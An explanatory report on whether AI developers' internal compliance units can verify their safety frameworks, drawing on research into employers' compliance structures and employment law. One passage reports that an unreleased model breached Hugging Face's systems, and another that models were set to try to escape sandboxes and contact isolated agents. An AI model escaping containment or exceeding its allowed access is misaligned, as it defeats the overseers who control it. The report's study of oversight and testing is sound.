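# Whether internal compliance units can verify AI developers' safety processes

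## What an internal compliance unit is and what it would have to verify

An internal compliance unit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company follows its own rules or the law. The companies that build the most capable AI models have published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and they rely largely on their own staff to check that colleagues follow them. How much those staff can verify is an open question, where verifying means establishing from evidence that a claim about a safety process is true. Researchers who study employers' compliance offices and grievance procedures have long asked a similar question about whether these structures change conduct or only signal good intentions.

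### Safety frameworks and who can see them at work

These rules are called safety frameworks. They set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, mostly for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these documents.

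Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches "Critical", safeguards are also required during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Each required step is a control, a specific action that should prevent or detect a failure. Other controls include a sign-off before employees may use a new model and a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour.

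Developers revise their safety policies, so anyone who checks compliance has to establish which version was in force on the day in question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

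Outsiders can read a safety framework, but they cannot watch staff apply it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between the people who implement a framework and practically everyone else. Those who lack this information include customers, governments, rival developers and the public, as well as many people inside the company, including senior managers, directors and employees who work on other projects.

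Directors are among them even though they can demand any document they like. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives do the work and hold the information. Non-executive directors serve part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the board wants to hear. A board could therefore believe that the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. Schuett points to the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. He treats those reports with caution and does not claim that better internal checks would have changed the outcome.

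### The three lines, and the complaints office beside them

Companies in other industries commonly use the Three Lines Model to divide the work of managing and checking risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model and last updated it in September 2024. The model's lines are roles, and one team may hold more than one.

People in the first line do the company's work, manage the risks that come with it and operate the controls. At an AI developer they would include the researchers who train a model, the engineers who build its sandbox (a sealed computing environment) and the staff who test for dangerous capabilities.

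Second-line staff oversee risk by providing specialist knowledge and by monitoring and challenging the first line. Compliance officers usually belong here. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a second-line body because its members oversee the framework and recommend safeguards to the executives who decide. The IIA allows a chief compliance officer to report directly to the board, and bank regulators sometimes require this. But the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

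Internal audit is the third line. Internal auditors test risk management and controls and report to the board, which hires and fires their head, approves their plan of work and can meet them without managers present. To stay independent, they also make no management decisions and give no opinion on any activity they have recently been responsible for. If a head of internal audit also runs part of the compliance programme, the IIA wants a qualified third party to check that part.

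Schuett writes that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that assessment. He adds that internal audit's independence is fragile in practice, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors.

A complaints office investigates whether particular allegations are true once someone comes forward. It doesn't run controls, oversee a class of risk or give the board a general opinion on whether controls work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a channel of this kind, through which staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible non-compliance. Such a channel can reveal a breach that no auditor thought to look for. But a year without complaints is only weak evidence that no breaches occurred, since employees may have noticed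 nothing, feared retaliation or doubted that speaking up would help. An auditor who samples cases and traces each one through the records doesn't depend in the same way on someone coming forward.

A company can have one unit both investigate complaints and test controls, but these are different tasks and yield different knowledge. The IIA notes that some organizations place investigations within internal audit and others keep them separate. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers at AI developers, while acknowledging that this is not one of its typical roles.

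*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found that AI developers commissioned outside tests of particular model capabilities and held security certificates. It found little evidence of assurance that developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

### Four questions inside the word "verify"

When a company announces that it has verified a safety process, it may mean that a step took place, that the step worked, or that the rule behind the step was good enough. A real control can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Who has reason to believe the announcement is a separate question.

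OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research inside sandboxes, internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. To establish that the review took place before employees began to use a model, a compliance unit needs a dated record of the review and a log of the first use. It also needs a complete list of the models employees used, which is easy to overlook. Nobody will notice that a review is missing if the model was never listed.

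What a checker can verify also depends on the kind of evidence it has. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources into structural information (such as organization charts and published policies), procedural information (such as internal reports), operational information (such as staff interviews), and technical information (such as code and monitoring systems). An organization chart that includes a review committee shows that the company intended to hold reviews. To find out whether it held them, a checker needs information from the other three categories.

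A review can take place on time and still catch nothing. Schuett lists several ways the tests it relies on can mislead: the developer may never have tested for the capability that matters, the model may behave differently in use than in the laboratory, and the people who run the tests may be the people who built the model and want to release it. A signed form would not reveal any of these problems. To find out whether a control works, someone has to try to defeat it. OpenAI reports doing this with its containment system by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents from which the system should isolate them.

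The rule may also be too weak even when staff follow it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A compliance unit could have correctly confirmed in June that every training run had its sandbox and still have missed that sandboxes alone were not enough.

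Homewood and colleagues make the corresponding distinction between compliance reviews, which check whether the company does what its framework says, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to deal with the risk. Both reviews therefore cover part of the question of whether a control works in practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also separates the two tasks. It provides for "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether risk management adheres to the framework, and for an assessment, at least once a year, of whether the framework is adequate.

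Loosely worded commitments are hard to verify. OpenAI writes that its determinations about a model's safeguards "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If a compliance unit found no record of such a review, that would not show a breach, because the wording permits a review but does not require one. Homewood and colleagues raise the same objection to optional clauses elsewhere, and warn that a compliance review of vague commitments can turn into box-ticking. They would replace such clauses with conditional ones that state what the company must do and what event triggers the obligation. Until a company does so, the most useful finding for its compliance staff to report may be that they cannot tell whether it complied.

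### Satisfying the board and satisfying the public

Assurance is the justified confidence that a check gives to someone who did not carry it out. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) uses the word for a statement that an auditor or manager issues to raise confidence. But such a statement can raise confidence without justifying it, and how much confidence it justifies depends on what the recipient can see.

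Suppose that OpenAI's compliance staff examine every move from research to internal deployment over a year. They find a timely review in all cases but two, trace those two to a clerical error, and give the whole file to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. The directors have good grounds for confidence, because they can read the logs, question the engineers, ask how the staff compiled the list of models, and order a second look at the two exceptions. The company then announces that an internal review confirmed adherence to its framework. The same check gives a member of the public very little, because she sees only a one-sentence statement from a company with an interest in being believed. She does not know what the staff examined or what they counted as an exception, and she cannot tell whether the company would have published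 a worse result.

Existing arrangements fall short of the hypothetical. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to present material changes in the text to the committee and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publish the findings of its compliance reviews or send them to the committee.

Disclosure could close some of this gap, but a company that publishes everything may expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. The usual alternative is to let an outsider see the file and report on it. In April 2026 Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in November for independent evaluators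 with access to companies' internal operations to judge whether safety practices and risk controls are adequate.

### How much a clean report is worth

Homewood and colleagues use the term "false positive" for a review that clears a company that is not complying. How much a clean report is worth depends mostly on how often that happens, as a small calculation shows. Its figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI developer.

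Suppose 80 of 100 safety processes comply with the framework, so a process picked at random has an 80% chance of complying. A compliance unit examines all 100 and clears 95% of the compliant processes and 70% of the non-compliant ones. It issues 90 clean reports, of which 76 are correct and 14 are wrong. A clean report therefore raises the chance that a process complies only from 80% to about 84%.

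A stricter unit that clears non-compliant processes only 15% of the time issues 3 wrong clean reports and the same 76 correct ones, so its clean reports are right about 96% of the time. In general, the chance of compliance after a clean report is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the prior chance of compliance, *a* is the rate at which the unit clears compliant processes, and *b* is the rate at which it clears non-compliant ones. The table keeps *p* at 80% and *a* at 95% and varies *b*.

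| Non-compliant processes that the unit clears | Clean reports per 100 processes | Wrong reports among them | Chance of compliance after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 19 | 80% |
| 70% | 90 | 14 | 84% |
| 40% | 84 | 8 | 90% |
| 15% | 79 | 3 | 96% |
| 5% | 77 | 1 | 99% |

In the top row, the unit clears good and bad processes equally often, so its reports carry no information about compliance, however long they are. Even if the lax unit never faulted a compliant process, the chance of compliance after a clean report would rise only from about 84% to about 85%. An adverse report from the lax unit is more informative than a clean one. The unit would fault 4 compliant processes and 6 non-compliant ones, so an adverse report lowers the chance of compliance from 80% to 40%.

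A second clean report adds some assurance if the compliance unit's mistakes are random, but if the unit passes bad processes because it never sees a certain kind of record, it will pass them again the next year.

Directors and the public may also draw different conclusions from a clean report. A director who has watched the unit at work may know whether it is strict or lax. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely has to average them, which puts the chance of compliance after a clean report at about 90%. An outsider who has less trust in companies that check themselves will estimate a chance closer to 84%.

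Bad processes are more likely to pass when managers pressure the people who check them, when employees keep quiet in interviews, or when a commitment is so vague that almost any conduct meets it. An outside reviewer can face pressure too, since it may want to keep a large client. To estimate how often its unit passes bad processes, a company could plant known faults in a sample of processes and count how many the unit finds, or have a second team repeat some of the checks without seeing the first team's results.

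## How employers' compliance structures came to count as compliance in law

A compliance unit's clean report is weak evidence for anyone who cannot tell whether the unit is strict or lax. American judges have faced a version of this problem in employment discrimination cases since the 1960s. An employer accused of discrimination would cite its equal opportunity office or grievance procedure (an internal process for investigating and deciding staff complaints), and the judge had to decide how much that proved. Over time, judges became more willing to treat the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

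Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, explained this change with a theory she called legal endogeneity. Under this theory, courts come to define compliance by the structures that regulated organizations have themselves adopted, so employers help set the standard by which judges later assess them. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) is the fullest statement of the theory and follows the process from an ambiguous statute through the workplace and back to the courts.

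### Professionals fill in an ambiguous law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But Congress did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what the word covered and how to measure their own compliance, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law*. Suppose a factory with an all-white workforce filled its vacancies by asking employees to recommend friends. Its managers could not have learned from the statute's wording alone whether this was lawful. The statute also did not list any office, policy or procedure that would have established that they complied.

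Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, asked why a growing number of employers gave nonunion staff due process protections, such as a formal way to contest a manager's decision, when neither the government nor a union had directly demanded them. She argued that law can change how employers govern their staff without prescribing any particular procedure. The new civil rights laws left employers unsure whether their old practices were still legal, and a formal procedure let them show that they took the law seriously.

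Professionals told employers which procedures to adopt. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, his 2018 review of *Working Law*, the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin writes that executives understood little about the specifics of compliance. He says personnel managers and diversity consultants exaggerated the legal risk and then sold measures to reduce it, many of which had originated in federal workplaces. Employment lawyers also told clients that compliance structures could protect them from liability, according to *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015).

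Employers then copied one another. They set up equal opportunity offices and discrimination grievance procedures, wrote formal discipline policies, and moved personnel decisions from single managers to panels. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman traced this spread with a nationwide survey of 346 organizations. The structures appealed to employers because a regulator or job applicant can easily see that a company has an equal opportunity office, while finding out whether managers promote people fairly takes a great deal of work.

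Sociologists call it symbolic adoption when an organization sets up a structure that signals compliance without changing the conduct it is meant to govern. Dobbin reads Edelman as saying that some executives adopt elaborate structures with no intention of changing how they hire or promote. But symbolic adoption does not require bad faith, and a personnel director may sincerely believe that a new procedure will help. The employer gains legitimacy from having the structure either way, so it loses nothing by never checking whether the procedure works, at least until someone else checks.

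The result is often decoupling, a gap between formal policy and practice, or between practice and its intended outcome. Krieger and colleagues describe several forms of it found in earlier research. Some companies appointed affirmative action managers without real authority to change discriminatory behaviour. Others introduced performance evaluations and formal discipline but failed to notice when managers used the paperwork to cover up discrimination. A judge reading a complete and orderly personnel file could not easily tell whether it had been used this way.

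### Legal rights become management problems

Once a complaint office exists, its staff have to decide what each complaint is about. Managers and personnel staff often recast legal rights as ordinary management matters, which Edelman called the "managerialization of law". Affirmative action became diversity management, which sometimes counted diversity in styles of dress alongside race. Staff came to treat racism and sexism as interpersonal difficulties, such as personality clashes or poor communication.

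If an engineer complains that her manager gives the best projects to men, a court would ask whether he does so because of her sex. A personnel officer who wants the team to work again may instead coach the manager, find the engineer a better project and record the matter as a communication problem. That may satisfy the engineer, but nobody has decided whether the manager discriminates, and the file will not help anyone who later tries to find out. If five women on his team complain over three years, the records may show five unrelated misunderstandings. An auditor who samples those records could confirm that the office handled every complaint on time and never learn what the complaints had in common.

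A complaint office also affects who goes to court. Employees take their complaints to the office, and some go no further because they regard a formal procedure as proof that the employer obeys the law, or expect a decision backed by so much procedure to be too expensive to challenge. According to Dobbin, Edelman's data show that plaintiffs' lawyers advise clients to drop their suits when an employer's lawyers produce a diversity programme, even a sham one. He also cites her review of psychological experiments and workplace studies, which found that a diversity seminar or an equal opportunity notice made people less likely to see discrimination.

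In the cases that remain, a large company has a further advantage because it expects to be in court again. It can quickly settle a case that might set a precedent in favour of workers and fight one that might set a precedent in its own favour. An employee who sues once has little reason to turn down a good settlement for the sake of future plaintiffs. Employers therefore partly choose the disputes from which judges develop the law.

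### Grievance procedures, from good advice to legal benefit

In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger studied the whole sequence for one structure, the equal opportunity grievance procedure. They compared what the personnel profession advised, when employers adopted the procedures, and how federal courts treated them.

"The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation: Grievance Procedures as Rational Myth" concluded that the professions had promoted grievance procedures as a rational response to the law, and that employers had adopted them to reduce costs and to symbolize compliance. Courts had then adjusted their idea of fairness to include the procedures. The article calls the procedures a "rational myth". Professionals recommended them before their benefits were well established, and the advice became more accurate once enough employers had followed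 it and judges had begun to treat the procedures as a mark of fairness.

A study of this kind can establish the order of events, which matters for the theory because if courts had required grievance procedures first, employers who adopted them would simply have been obeying the law. The order does not show that the procedures failed the people who used them. Judges might have accepted a common practice because it was a good one, and only research on what happens to complaints and careers can settle whether it was.

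### What Faragher and Ellerth give the employer

The Supreme Court made employers' complaint procedures part of harassment law in June 1998, when it decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on the same day. Both cases concerned an employer's liability for sexual harassment by a supervisor.

If a supervisor's harassment ended in a tangible employment action, such as dismissal, demotion or an undesirable reassignment, the employer is liable and the complaint procedure offers no defence. Otherwise, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's preventive or corrective opportunities or to avoid the harm in some other way. The employer can offer a complaint procedure as evidence of reasonable care, and the employee's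 failure to use it as evidence that she acted unreasonably.

An employee who does not use the procedure can therefore lose her claim against the employer even if the harassment was real and serious. Suppose a supervisor makes sexual remarks to a sales assistant for a year but never cuts her pay or dismisses her. The company gave her a policy naming someone to contact outside her chain of command, and it has acted promptly on earlier complaints. If she tells no one before she resigns and sues, the company has a strong defence, but its defence would be very weak if she had complained and it had done nothing.

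Courts often have to decide whether fear of retaliation makes an employee's silence reasonable. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, receives about 80,000 of them a year. Dobbin reports that only a small fraction of the people who complain receive any benefit, and that nearly half say their employer retaliated against them. These allegations are not proof, and people who have suffered retaliation may be more likely than others to complain to a federal agency. Even so, the figures make it hard to assume that an employee who stays silent has misjudged her position.

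Dobbin thinks that the 1998 decisions let judges ignore evidence of widespread harassment and simply check for a grievance procedure, but the rulings require more than that. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard for a city that had a written policy against sexual harassment. The city still lost, because it had never circulated the policy among its beach staff and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass the supervisors who were harassing them. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman at Burlington, knew about the company's policy but told no one in authority about her supervisor's conduct. The Court let her case proceed and gave Burlington the chance to prove the defence. A judge who follows *Faragher* closely would ask who had heard of the procedure and whether it let employees bypass the accused manager, but how many judges do so is an empirical question.

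### How often judges look behind the structure

Edelman and four co-authors tried to measure this across discrimination law as a whole. Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and coded how each judge dealt with the employer's structures. They separated three levels of reliance. Consider a warehouse worker who claims that his employer dismissed him because he is Black:

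- The judge may mention that the company has an equal opportunity policy and draw nothing from it.
- The judge may treat the policy as relevant to whether the company discriminated.
- The judge may conclude from the policy that the company did not discriminate, without examining whether the policy was adequate or effective. Only this counts as judicial deference.

As employers' compliance structures became more common, judges increasingly treated them as relevant and deferred to them. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they could not observe. The main example is disparate treatment, in which a plaintiff claims that the employer intentionally treated her worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The judge has to infer intent from circumstances, and the employer can offer a formal policy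 as one of them.

Judges deferred even more often in disparate treatment cases than in hostile work environment cases, where the Supreme Court had made complaint procedures part of the legal test. Perhaps judges ask whether the employer has met the test when there is an explicit one, but look for any sign of good faith when they have to decide an open question about intent. But only opinions from the last year and a half of the sample could have applied the Court's 1998 rulings, so the comparison is a poor guide to later harassment cases.

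Judges deferred more to compliance structures as the structures spread, even though the structures were probably becoming weaker evidence of fair treatment. Suppose that half of all employers treat staff fairly, and that 40% of the fair employers and 10% of the unfair ones have an equal opportunity office. Judges who learn that an employer has such an office should raise their estimate of the chance that it is fair from 50% to 80%. If the office becomes standard, so that 95% of fair employers and 90% of unfair ones have it, the estimate should rise only to about 51%. These figures are invented, but the evidence weakens whenever unfair employers catch up with fair ones in adopting a structure.

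Krieger and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most federal judges have held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones, so formal personnel procedures look to them like signs of a rational employer. Judges also presume that discrimination is unusual. Like other people, judges under time pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgments, and they may associate a familiar policy with fairness before examining it. This last explanation comes from psychological research on judges in general, and the study of judicial opinions did not test it.

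The researchers then used logistic regression on the same set of opinions to test whether deference affects who wins. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. Employers were much more likely to win when judges considered the presence of compliance structures in their reasoning about discrimination without examining whether the structures were adequate.

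The effect was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise favour plaintiffs more than conservative judges do, so sympathy for employers alone would not easily explain it. A liberal judge may see a grievance procedure as the kind of protection civil rights law was meant to produce, and so be less inclined to question it. If so, appointing decision-makers who care about the law's aims might not solve the problem.

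The evidence that judges increasingly deferred to these structures is stronger than any estimate of how many employees lost because of it. The researchers took both the reasoning and the result from judicial opinions, and a judge who had already decided for the employer on other grounds might cite its policies to strengthen the opinion. Some of the association between deference and employer wins could therefore arise because the result shaped the reasoning. The sample also leaves out disputes that settled or never reached court, where the structures may have had their largest effect by persuading people not to sue.

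### When a symbol might still work

Few of Edelman's academic readers dispute her basic account. They disagree mostly about how much room it leaves for structures that do some good. Dobbin calls her evidence overwhelming, and adds that many common measures do little or nothing for equal opportunity and that some routinely backfire. But he allows that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity. He objects to employers' reason for keeping them, which is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court". If he is right, employers will keep useless procedures as readily as effective ones, as long as judges accept both.

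Dobbin's research with Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly gives more reason for hope than his review does. They found that some structures did increase the number of women and minority managers, chiefly those with tangible goals for which someone holds the employer accountable.

Robin Stryker takes a more mixed view of managerialization in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019). She argues that managerial versions of law do not always harm race and gender equality at work. For example, an employer that thinks of harassment as a cause of staff turnover has turned a civil right into a business problem, but may remove a harasser faster than a court would. But she thinks the logics of market capitalism and liberal legality often make managerialization harmful, and also block reforms that would reduce judicial deference. On this view, the outcome depends on the conditions the compliance office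 works under. The employer in the example has a business reason to act against a harasser who is an unpopular junior manager, but also to protect one who is its best salesman.

Catherine Albiston, who co-wrote *When Organizations Rule*, turned the disagreement into a research question in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) by asking under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. Her question assumes that a structure can both signal compliance and change conduct. This seems right, since a grievance procedure can impress a judge and also get a harasser dismissed. Albiston also asked how power affects which symbols become established, and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. Employers presumably find it easier to adopt a training course than an office that can overrule a senior manager, so the structures that spread most widely may be those that threaten managers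 least.

### The conditions that favour the process

Edelman built her theory on employment law, but other researchers have since applied it to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. Dobbin gives the example of financial reporting. After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Corporations proposed new ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants drafted standard guidelines that he describes as toothless. The sequence closely resembles the one in employment law, with regulators in place of judges.

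These cases and the studies of employers suggest what to look for in a new field. The conditions in the table make the process more likely, but none of them alone shows that a particular structure is ineffective.

| Condition | How it appeared in employment law | What to ask about another field |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous law | Congress banned discrimination without clearly defining it | Could two honest people read the rule and disagree about whether a company complied? |
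| No clear outcome measure | Judges had to infer a manager's intention | Can anyone observe the result the law is meant to produce? |
| Professional intermediaries | Consultants, personnel managers and lawyers designed and recommended the structures | Who advises companies on compliance, and do they earn more if a structure spreads? |
| Decision-makers who accept structures as proof | Judges inferred fair treatment from policies they had not examined | Does the judge or regulator test the structure, or only confirm that it exists? |
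| Enforcement by people with few resources | Individual employees had to sue large companies | Who would bring a challenge, and what would they need to know? |

Employers' compliance structures should be less likely to count as compliance in law when the government sets standards and checks whether employers meet them. In the 1970s the federal government did this for companies that held federal contracts. A contractor's written agreement might contain goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and anyone with the figures could see whether the contractor had kept to them. Dobbin says that President Reagan gutted this system and that nothing like it has existed since. He cites Anthony Chen's argument that civil rights activists might have done better to wait for a stronger law than the 1964 Act, one that created an agency with the power to set standards for employers.

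AI safety frameworks meet several of the conditions. Some of their commitments are too loosely worded to check. The most important outcome is avoiding a catastrophe, but a year without one is weak evidence of good safeguards, because catastrophes would be rare even with poor ones. Developers also wrote their frameworks before any law required them to, and lawmakers have already drawn on those frameworks. Company practice may therefore enter AI law through statutes, and do so sooner than it entered employment law, where the process took decades of court decisions.

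The comparison is weaker for technical safeguards because they can be tested directly. An engineer can attack a model's sandbox again after each change, whereas a judge cannot rerun a promotion decision with a candidate of another race to see whether the manager would have chosen differently. The results of such attacks would give a regulator a kind of evidence that no equal opportunity office could have supplied about a manager's intentions. But the regulator would have to ask for them, because checking only that the company had a containment policy would repeat the judges' mistake of treating a policy's existence as evidence of compliance.

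## When internal compliance structures change conduct: the evidence

Judges often credited employers' compliance structures without asking whether they worked. Social scientists have tried to find out by comparing workplaces before and after they adopted a structure, sending test inquiries to company hotlines, and checking whether industrial plants kept promises to police themselves. Some structures changed conduct, mainly where a specific person or committee was accountable for the result or where a regulator was watching. Others, including some of the most popular, changed little or made matters worse.

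### Two ways a policy can fail

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish policy–practice decoupling, where staff don't follow a policy, from means–ends decoupling, where staff follow it but it doesn't achieve its intended result. They argue that researchers had concentrated on the first and overlooked the second, which they consider more common and more consequential.

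*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) gives an example of a policy that people quietly ignore. University departments now advertise jobs openly, but their heads still ask friends for leads. Suppose another department advertises every post and never asks friends, but still hires the same kind of people as before because its job descriptions require qualifications that few others have. An auditor who compared hiring practice with the policy would fault the first departments and pass this one, even though its policy has not changed who gets hired.

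A compliance review could show whether an AI developer's staff follow its safety framework, but the company would need an adequacy review to learn whether the framework is effective.

According to Bromley and Powell, when nobody can see whether an activity produces its intended result, efforts to monitor it make internal structures more complex, keep the organization constantly reforming itself, and often divert resources from its core goals. A company that cannot tell whether its safety reviews prevent accidents may respond to each accident by adding another committee and another form. Frequent revision of a safety policy is therefore ambiguous evidence. The company may be learning, or it may be changing the policy because it cannot tell whether the last version worked.

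A gap between policy and practice does not prove bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures developed such gaps in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm worked out their own responses without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. An investigator who looks only for deception will miss the unplanned gaps. Seventeen firms are enough to establish that both kinds occur, but too few to estimate how often.

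### What followed when employers made someone responsible

Kalev and colleagues tested whether diversity programmes achieved their stated purpose. They obtained the annual workforce reports that medium and large private employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They also interviewed a manager at each sampled workplace, usually from human resources, about which of seven programmes it had used and when each began and ended. The final sample covered 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace. The outcomes were the shares of management jobs held by white men, white women, Black women and Black men a year later.

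Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff all made someone responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals based on the local labour market, and employers are expected under federal rules to put a named officer in charge of it. On a diversity committee, people from different departments propose remedies and monitor the results. Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which rate managers on their diversity record, were meant instead to reduce managers' bias. Networking and mentoring programmes were meant to make women and minority employees less isolated.

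The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which compares each workplace with itself over time and removes changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. They measured each group's presence in management as odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of management jobs. A programme with a coefficient of *β* on the logarithm of the odds changes the odds by 100 × (e^*β* − 1) per cent. For Black women, the coefficient for diversity committees was 0.242, so the odds rose by 27 per cent.

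| Programme | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women's odds | Black women's odds | Black men's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | 39% | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Diversity evaluations | 19% | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
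| Networking | 19% | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | 11% | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

These percentages can make small changes look large. In the average workplace that set up a committee, Black women held 1.4% of management jobs beforehand and, by the model's estimate, 1.8% with the committee in place. White women's share rose from 23% to about 26%. The researchers call the effects of even the best programmes modest.

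Diversity training shows why measuring results matters. Among workplaces that trained their managers, 70% made the training compulsory and 98% used live instructors. Employers carried out their policy of training managers, yet management became no more diverse. An auditor could not have detected this failure from attendance records, even complete ones.

Employers were also twice as likely to have training as to have a committee, although a committee needed neither extra staff nor expensive consultants. This is consistent with Dobbin's complaint that employers keep measures because those measures work in court. But managers may have bought training because they believed that biased individuals were the problem.

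Training and the other weaker programmes worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible. At those workplaces, training and evaluations did more for white women, networking did more for Black men, and mentoring did more for Black women. Additional formal personnel policies, such as job descriptions and promotion guidelines, were associated with slightly lower odds for Black women and Black men.

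Kalev and colleagues favour an explanation from the sociology of organizations. If everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is no one's main job, managers neglect it when they have production targets to meet. An officer who has to compare this year's figures with last year's will notice when a department has stopped promoting women, and can ask why. However, the researchers did not observe officers or committees at work, so this mechanism is an inference from the pattern of results.

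### How much employers' own choices could explain

Employers chose which programmes to adopt, and those that appointed a diversity manager may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kalev and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 89 California state agencies that illustrates the problem. Agencies with affirmative action programmes desegregated jobs more slowly, but they were better integrated to begin with and may have had less room to improve, so their slower progress need not mean that the programmes did harm.

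Comparing each workplace with its own past removes lasting differences of this kind, but not the effects of other changes made at the same time as the programme. If a new chief executive appoints a diversity manager and in the same month tells department heads to promote more women, any effect of that instruction would appear in the statistics as an effect of the diversity manager.

The researchers looked for signs of this in several ways. They tested whether an unrecorded event in the two or three years before adoption, such as a looming lawsuit, could account for the results, and their estimates hardly changed. The results were also similar when they dropped every workplace that never adopted a given programme. Early adopters, who might have been the most committed employers, gained no more from the programmes than late ones. However, the effect of affirmative action plans on white men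 and white women was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when the researchers allowed each year's error to depend on the previous year's.

These checks make it unlikely that committed employers account for the whole pattern, but they cannot rule out the influence of a new chief executive who acts in the same year the programme starts. Only randomly assigning programmes to companies could do that, and few companies would let a researcher decide who runs their compliance.

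The outcome measure has limits too. The government reports put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so they cannot show whether women and Black employees reached senior posts. They also count managers rather than acts of discrimination, so an employer's figures could improve because it promoted more women, even if it kept ignoring complaints from women it already employed.

### The same training with and without a regulator

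Companies with federal contracts must follow affirmative action rules, so Kalev and colleagues could compare diversity training at companies with and without these obligations. At companies without contracts, the odds that a manager was a white woman fell by 9% after training began, and the odds for Black women fell by 11%. Among contractors, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for Black men. The researchers think contractors did better because the rules led them to assign responsibility for compliance. The rules require the officer in charge to have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management".

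Federal contracting rules seem to have had more effect once someone checked compliance. Signing a federal contract did not by itself make management more diverse, but after a government compliance review, in which officials examine a contractor's record, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men. Only 32% of the contractors in the study had ever had a review. Discrimination lawsuits also preceded gains for all three groups studied, the largest a 15% rise in the odds for white women.

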